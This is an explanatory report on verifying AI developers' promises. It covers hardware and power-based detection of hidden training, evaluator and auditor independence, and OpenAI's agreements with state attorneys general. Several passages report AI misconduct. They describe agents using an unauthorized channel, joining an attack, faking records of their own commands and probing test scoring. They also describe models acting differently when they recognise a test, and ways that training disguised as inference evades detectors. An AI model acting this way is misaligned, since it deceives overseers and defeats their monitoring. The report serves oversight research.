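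A developer could still carry out a secret run inside the data centre, but it would struggle to get the results out without leaving a trace. The design relies on someone monitoring the building for other cables and hidden transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

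### Re-running samples

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. A verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, and rerun the training with the program and data the developer declared. If the declaration is accurate, the result should closely match the later checkpoint. For a declared run of 9 × 10^25 operations, rerunning a thousandth of the work would take 100 chips about ten days.

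Both sides have to trust the facility where this happens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one arrangement in which the verifier supplies and guards the computers, so the developer can't rig the test, and the developer controls what leaves the building, so the verifier can't take the model. The verifier might learn only whether the declaration passed.

A match shows that the declared steps produce the declared result. The verifier also has to rule out that the developer produced the record with much less computation than it claimed, because a developer could exaggerate its permitted work to hide a secret run. The record is harder to fake if the developer must use random starting values and a random data order that it can't choose. Researchers have tested these safeguards only in limited experiments, and the order can't be randomized in advance if the model generates new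 training data as it learns. Small differences between chips can also prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference in results to accept.

### Looking for undeclared computation

The verifier also compares the declared work with the chips' total activity. This is difficult because no simple external sign shows how much a chip is computing. Depending on the work and the software, a chip may perform from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of the operations it is theoretically capable of.

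One method assumes that the developer works efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization).

Suppose a chip's peak speed is 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job runs at half that speed. A declared run of 5 × 10^25 operations should then take 13.9 million chip-hours. If electricity meters show that the chips were active for 20 million chip-hours, the extra 6.1 million would be enough for 2.2 × 10^25 undeclared operations.

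That is less than a quarter of the threshold, and the developer may have hidden nothing. It would also have needed 20 million chip-hours if its software had run at 35 percent of peak speed instead of 50 percent. This method can therefore make an inefficient company look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could help such companies improve their efficiency.

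Another method estimates the number of operations the chips perform by multiplying the energy they use by the operations they perform per unit of energy. But this efficiency varies with the type of work, the cooling system and the surrounding temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. For the developer with 100,000 chips, an error of that size would use up about a third to two-thirds of the 3.2 percent margin.

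The verifier can also compare the pattern of the chips' activity with what it expects from the declared work. Researchers have looked for distinctive fluctuations in power use, because other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can use just as much power in total.

### Tests in 2026

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200, an AI chip. From these measurements, they could distinguish training from non-AI work and from inference, which means running a trained model. Their method was 97 percent accurate on models that were not used to develop it. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. A version of the detector designed to resist such disguises detected at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases, even though it was developed without examples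 of the disguise being tested.

Other researchers have avoided external sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already provide, so the monitoring doesn't slow them down. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that a classifier of this kind by Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. But the classifier caught only 43 percent of training when it was disguised in one way that the classifier had not been prepared for.

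Kimpson tried to avoid this problem by training the detector only on the declared work, which consisted of inference and idle time, and having it flag anything different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

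The method relies on accurate recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson built the monitor from recordings of only one kind of declared work, it raised an alarm almost constantly during idle time, so the fault was obvious. A partial omission was more dangerous. When idle time was missing from the recordings used to train the detector but present in those used to set its alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An operator could cause a similar failure by training while the verifier made the recordings. The verifier can expose some, but not all, of these faults by running a known training job and checking that it sets off the alarm.

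These experiments are a long way from monitoring a data centre. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator that adjusted its methods to defeat the detector. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the regulator would get about 27,000 a day. It could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a secret run above 10^26 operations would need thousands of chips for months. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes measuring the power of a whole facility, which would require far fewer sensors. But without access to real data, the study tested its method on simulated power use.

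The promise to give notice permits most training, so detecting training reveals very little about whether the developer has kept it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this kind of classification as too coarse to establish compliance by itself, but it could still be useful at a site the developer had declared inference-only. The verifier could then concentrate its re-runs on the other sites.

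Scher and Thiergart suggest making inference-only sites physically unsuitable for large training runs. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within each group but very slow connections to the outside. The groups could still produce text for customers but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that training requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes both limits of this kind and re-running declared work. Such limits would restrict the developer more than the promise does, because the developer could not easily switch those chips to permitted training.

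### Six layers of verification

The broad goal of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to verify that large-scale AI development and deployment comply with rules on models, data and code. "Large-scale" means using thousands of advanced chips for several months.

The paper divides this goal into four parts that closely match the steps above. The verifier must establish that the developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden collections of chips. For the notice promise, following the rules means that each declared model either stayed below 10^26 operations or had a notice filed on time.

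A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest part of the verification system, so better power sensors would make no difference if using hidden chips were easier than fooling the sensors.

The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips sign records of their own work | Chips may have flaws, and the verifier may not trust their maker |
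| **Network taps** | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Physical sensors** | Measurements such as power use, combined with re-runs | The results are imprecise |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees report breaches | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |
| **Staff interviews** | Employees answer the verifier's questions | Employees may lie without detection |
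| **National intelligence** | Governments gather information themselves | Other parties can't easily check it |

The layers are only partly independent. For example, chips that block forbidden work offer little protection until someone has found the factories, and perhaps the older data centres, that could supply chips without this feature.

The verification layers that depend on people can reveal attempts to defeat the technical ones. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large project could be hard to keep secret. But this protection will weaken if companies automate more of their research and need fewer people to carry out a run.

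### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues likewise judge that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

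Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about acting soon. They agree that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research, but they think inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. They therefore consider many agreements feasible even at short notice if governments have the political will.

The reports differ partly because they assume different levels of difficulty. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that the rules must cover military and intelligence work. A regulator checking one company's commercial data centres would have an easier task.

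The reports agree that more research is needed, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share contributors. Aaron Scher contributed to both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the Oxford Martin report, and Miles Brundage to both the Oxford Martin report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The 2026 experiments provide more direct evidence and strengthen the case for sensors on individual chips, but they don't show that anyone can install and protect thousands of sensors or combine their readings into a reliable total.

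### Chips that enforce a promise

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would go further by building compliance checks into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret keys that make these certificates trustworthy, and it could also permanently disable the chip.

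The second processor could also enforce rules. A developer could bind itself by loading a rule onto its chips and giving up the power to change it for a year. Under the notice promise, the chips would jointly count the operations used on each model. They would stop at 10^26 operations unless they had a digital receipt showing that the developer had notified the regulator at least 30 days earlier.

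The receipt would have to be automatic, since a regulator that could refuse to issue it would have a veto over training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to avoid this veto. A few of the developer's own chips would authorize the others to run, while the verifier monitored all communication with those few. The verifier would know about every authorization but could not block any.

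Such a rule would come closer than a contract or a law to the unbreakable commitments that many game theorists assume. But the developer could not escape a mistaken rule until it expired, so it matters who controls the software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they install an update regularly, perhaps every three months. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

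Security is a serious obstacle. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module in 2020, although the module had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after making a chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but accept that early versions may be less secure or support only simpler rules.

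Replacing 4 million existing chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But partial upgrades may provide weaker protection, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would stay in use for years with limited guarantees or none. A developer with safeguards only on its new chips could secretly carry out a run on the old ones.

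The same mechanism could be misused. If chips can block an unannounced training run, whoever controls the rules might make them block other work. A government could disable a foreign rival's data centres or punish a company it disliked. Requiring several parties to approve any restriction would reduce this risk, but it would also slow urgent changes. For a promise that only requires notice, it seems more proportionate to have the chips report their work and leave any penalty to a court.

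### What a domestic regulator needs

Much of this research assumes that one government is trying to deceive another, possibly with help from chip makers and cloud companies. A domestic regulator usually faces only a company, and the law may let it demand records, enter buildings and question staff. Scher and Thiergart list domestic regulation and less capable opponents as a priority for future research.

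| Method | Use for a domestic regulator with legal access |
|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | Still needed, but easier with purchase records and cloud bills |
| **Declarations and hashes** | Still needed, with penalties for false records |
| **Re-running samples** | Still useful, perhaps at the developer's own site under supervision |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Still useful, with legal protection for staff |
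| **Inspecting chips for hidden functions** | Unnecessary if the regulator trusts the chip's designer |
| **Separate power sensors** | Unnecessary if the regulator trusts the chip's own counters |
| **A neutral facility that rival states trust** | Usually unnecessary |
| **Intelligence operations** | Usually unnecessary, because the regulator can demand evidence |

Computing use is simplest to verify when a developer rents its chips. Cloud companies commonly charge by the chip-hour, so their bills provide an independent record of how many chip-hours the developer used. If the developer rents from several companies, the regulator has to combine their records. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect a training run split between providers if each provider can identify the type of work it hosts.

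The regulator has less independent evidence about a company such as Google, which designs AI chips and runs its own data centres. No outside supplier could confirm the readings from the company's own counters, so the regulator might need separate sensors. The regulator's legal access also usually stops at the border, so it might need a foreign government's help if a developer rents chips abroad.

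Confidentiality still matters in domestic regulation, because a regulator that kept copies of several companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers. It remains sensible for the developer to keep the files and give the regulator only hashes, even if the law would let the regulator collect everything.

### What compute records cannot show

Perfect computing records could establish that the developer gave notice of every run above 10^26 operations, but not whether a model was dangerous. Two developers might each use 9 × 10^25 operations, one to train a model that forecasts the weather and the other to train a model that can help design viruses. Records of the data and code would help distinguish the two, but someone would still have to test what the models could do.

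The records could help verify a promise about release by showing when a developer began serving a model to large numbers of customers. Matching hashes could show that the evaluator had tested the same weights the developer used to serve those customers. But the records wouldn't show whether the company's managers had studied the evaluator's report, ignored it or pressed the evaluator to change it.

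## Verifying decisions through auditors and evaluators

Computing records leave out most of what people decide. To find out whether a developer kept the release promise, by waiting for an outside evaluator's report, a verifier needs evidence of five facts:

- which version of the model the evaluator tested, and with which safeguards switched on
- whether the developer released that same version
- when the report arrived, and when the release began
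- who decided to release the model, and whether they had read the report
- whether the promise covered internal use and, if so, when that use began

The first three are enough for the promise as written. The fourth matters if managers must consider or follow the report, and the fifth matters if the model could do harm before any customer sees it.

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so the evaluator may have tested a slightly different version. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A developer may release a launch candidate unchanged or train it further first. Comparing hashes of the tested and released models would show whether they are identical.

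A report can also arrive on time but be worth little if the evaluators had too few days to test the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A developer could keep the release promise with a four-day test, so the promise should also set a minimum time for testing.

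### Four sources of evidence

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with a rule or a promise, mainly by checking records such as version logs and meeting minutes. In an embedded evaluation, outside assessors work inside the company with ongoing access to its models, records and staff. A protected disclosure is a report by an employee whom the law protects from retaliation.

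| | Model evaluation | Compliance audit | Embedded evaluation | Protected disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version tested** | Yes | Yes, from records | Yes | Sometimes |
| **Same version released** | No | Yes, from hashes | Yes, with access to release records | Can expose a switch |
| **Dates of report and release** | Date of report only | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed |
| **Who decided, and on what basis** | No | Only what the records show | Often, from talking to staff | Yes, if a witness comes forward |
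| **Internal use** | No | If the audit covers it | If the agreement covers it | Yes, if a witness comes forward |

An evaluation and a small compliance audit would be enough to verify the basic release promise. The auditor would compare two hashes and two dates, which might take a day. Embedded evaluators cost far more and are most useful for finding out how managers reached a decision or what the company did with a model internally.

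### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An assessor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it can see and whether it can publish what it finds. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, which later collapsed.

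The best experimental evidence comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

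Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for a two-year experiment. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful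 under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central pool. The scheme would also be harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure the same chimney twice, but nobody has a true reading of how much a model would help someone build a weapon. If a fund paid evaluators for matching one another's results, it would reward them for agreeing even when they were all wrong. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while AI has a handful of frontier developers and not many more organizations able to test their models.

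The lesson applies best to facts that a second auditor can check, such as versions and dates. For the rest, it could help if companies funded assessments without choosing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million.

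### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include staff of Transluce and other evaluators, who would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter. It sets five conditions:

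1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with one, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
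4. Companies can't punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The first condition lets a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, much as the plants in Gujarat did. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if its current fee doesn't depend on the result. The fourth condition partly addresses this by requiring funding that would continue after a bad report.

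In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it difficult to criticize them. Rotating auditors would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

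### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an "embedded evaluator", and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Accenture's role includes checking whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, though Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly for now, but AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic wants long-term funding to come from pooled or government sources.

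Accenture doesn't appear to meet the letter's first condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025. A damning report from Accenture could hurt sales of a product it helps promote.

Anthropic has also given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, according to comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One commenter, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, welcomed the step but thought six people could not audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

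METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR has disclosed that it depends on companies for access to unreleased models and free computing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16. One of them, Transluce, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they differ considerably from what Anthropic has promised.

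| | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Anthropic chose the firm | OpenAI chose the organization and must approve each member of the team |
| **Payment** | Anthropic pays | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| **Access** | "Comparable to an employee's" | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
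| **Publication** | Anthropic may redact sensitive material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's unredacted findings and can also hear its complaints.

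A second assessor, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from them on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. If other employees approach the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

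*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which would matter a great deal under the release promise. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that managers released a model without opening the evaluator's report. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The terms protect OpenAI from office rumours, but also give it considerable influence over evidence of its own decisions.

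Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The company told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

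What assessors examine matters more than whether they have access to Slack when verifying a commitment. As thezvi noted, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine the models, and the tests and monitors that OpenAI uses on them. A longer Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to examining who decided and why, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

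### Audit duties and the auditors' qualifications

Anthropic and OpenAI can decline to renew these agreements when they expire. A legal duty to undergo an audit, like the one in Illinois' SB 315, would take that choice away. But a duty alone doesn't make the auditor independent. Gujarat's plants also had to undergo audits, yet most of their violations went unreported while the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

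California bill AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a register would help the state identify bad auditors, but it would leave the financial tie between auditor and client in place.

Under the White House Accord, companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but neither kind of rule applies to those auditors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Accord would let a signatory hire the consultants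 who designed its controls to judge whether those controls work.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much a small outside team can learn about a company's models when the company cooperates, and how the terms of access limit what the team can conclude. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe both in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

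The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation. The team first spent two days at the company, working with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a broader set. The final evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

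Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the evidence was complete by searching the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board, although many individual transcripts had small gaps.

With this evidence, the team established that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel, that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. The team also found that at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own commands. All the fakes it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

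The team had too little time to read everything, so it relied heavily on AI agents. The agents made mistakes, which the team sometimes took a long time to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. The team saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

Before the investigation, METR had said that a thorough one would require running all the models involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and some interviews. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope.

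The report did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It is therefore good evidence about what the models did, but it can't establish whether OpenAI had kept any promise about controlling them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team stated in the report that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. A company under a legal duty to admit investigators would have less of this influence.

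METR later examined how fast Anthropic was developing its models, using internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted a lot, and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would have shown other companies how to go faster. Even if the redactions are justified, a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version.

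### When employees speak up

An employee who was present when managers decided to release a model may be the only source on their reasons. Employees can also tell an auditor which records to ask for.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients of these reports.

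In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if the company was right, other employees might now be afraid to answer an assessor's questions, as Balesni said his former colleagues were.

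An agreement with an evaluator could address this fear by treating conversations on agreed subjects as authorized. The evaluator would have to keep the employee's name and any trade secrets confidential, and the company could still act against someone who leaked material to a competitor. Disclosures would remain an unreliable way to monitor a promise, because they depend on somebody noticing a breach and risking their career to report it. They work better alongside audits, since managers have less reason to falsify records when they know an employee could contradict them.

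### When the tests themselves are weak

A critic could accept all these arrangements and still object that evaluators don't know how to tell whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluating systems that act on their own, or in groups, is even harder because more things can affect the result.

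Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the person. Chiodo would address this by sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be watched. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use can't reveal new problems before they happen.

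A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A test finds the capability 60 percent of the time if it is there, and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3 percent.

If the model can hide the capability in half of the cases where the test would have found it, passing the test lowers the chance that it has the capability only to 7.2 percent. An auditor with the right records could still be almost certain that the developer had waited for the report.

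The auditor would have verified a procedure rather than safety. METR (2025) similarly reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and explained why it rejected the others. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones. The review was good evidence that OpenAI had improved its tests, but it could not show that the published model was harmless.

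The objection is strongest against a promise to release only "safe" models, because no auditor could confirm that the developer had kept it. It is much weaker against the release promise, which requires only a report. Even an imperfect test sometimes catches a dangerous model, and the wait gives the regulator time to react. Mallen also thought evaluations had produced fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

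Customers and officials may read "evaluated" as "safe". In its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports specify which claim a test was designed to support. For example, an evaluator could report that a particular model version scored 42 on the agreed test after 20 business days, with its safeguards switched off. An auditor can check each part of that statement, and a reader can see how much it does not establish.

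## OpenAI's commitments to the California and Delaware attorneys general

An evaluator's report can prevent harm only if someone at the developer has the power and a reason to act on it. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, addresses both by specifying who can stop a release and what OpenAI's directors may consider when they make decisions about safety. It doesn't require any particular test before a release.

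California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the business, and California law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a similar role because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

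OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After both attorneys general pressed it to reconsider, the company announced a plan in 2025 for the nonprofit to control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

### What California gave up

In a *Memorandum of Understanding* dated October 27, 2025, California Attorney General Bonta promised not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, provided that the nonprofit's board approved the plan, OpenAI had left out no material facts, and nothing changed so much that the information OpenAI had provided needed updating.

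Bonta reserved all his other rights, including the rights to investigate and sue OpenAI, and he used both a year later. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so neither a new attorney general nor a new OpenAI chief executive can end it alone.

The agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court but sets no fine for a breach. A judge might order OpenAI to carry out a term it had ignored. But Bonta's strongest threat was to oppose the restructuring, which OpenAI completed that same month. If he later found that OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that his promise no longer held. A court would probably still be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had relied on it.

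### What OpenAI promised

On safety and security issues, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

The agreement also protects the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees safety in model development and deployment. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

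The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety and security.

The committee can stop a release without waiting for a model to reach a certain score, which avoids the kind of argument that OpenAI had with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the agreement doesn't require the committee to stop any particular release. It could approve every model and still comply, as long as its members honestly believed that each release served the mission.

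OpenAI remains free to make most commercial decisions, including setting its prices, choosing its products and research, and raising money from whomever it likes. The nonprofit must approve a few major changes, such as a sale of material assets or an amendment to the company's mission. OpenAI also promised to keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties.

### What the attorney general gets to see

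The table sets out the main monitoring terms.

| | What OpenAI must provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Meetings** | Senior company staff every quarter and a nonprofit board committee twice a year, with timely information | OpenAI prepares the information |
| **Notice of major changes** | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents | No express power to block the change |
| **Paid experts** | Reimbursement for experts the attorney general hires | Only for reviewing changes that require the 21 days' notice |
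| **Public reports** | A report on progress toward the mission at least once a year | No list of required contents |
| **The committee's contract** | A copy, and prompt copies of material amendments | An amendment may already be in force |
| **The committee's authority** | Advance notice of material changes | No minimum period |

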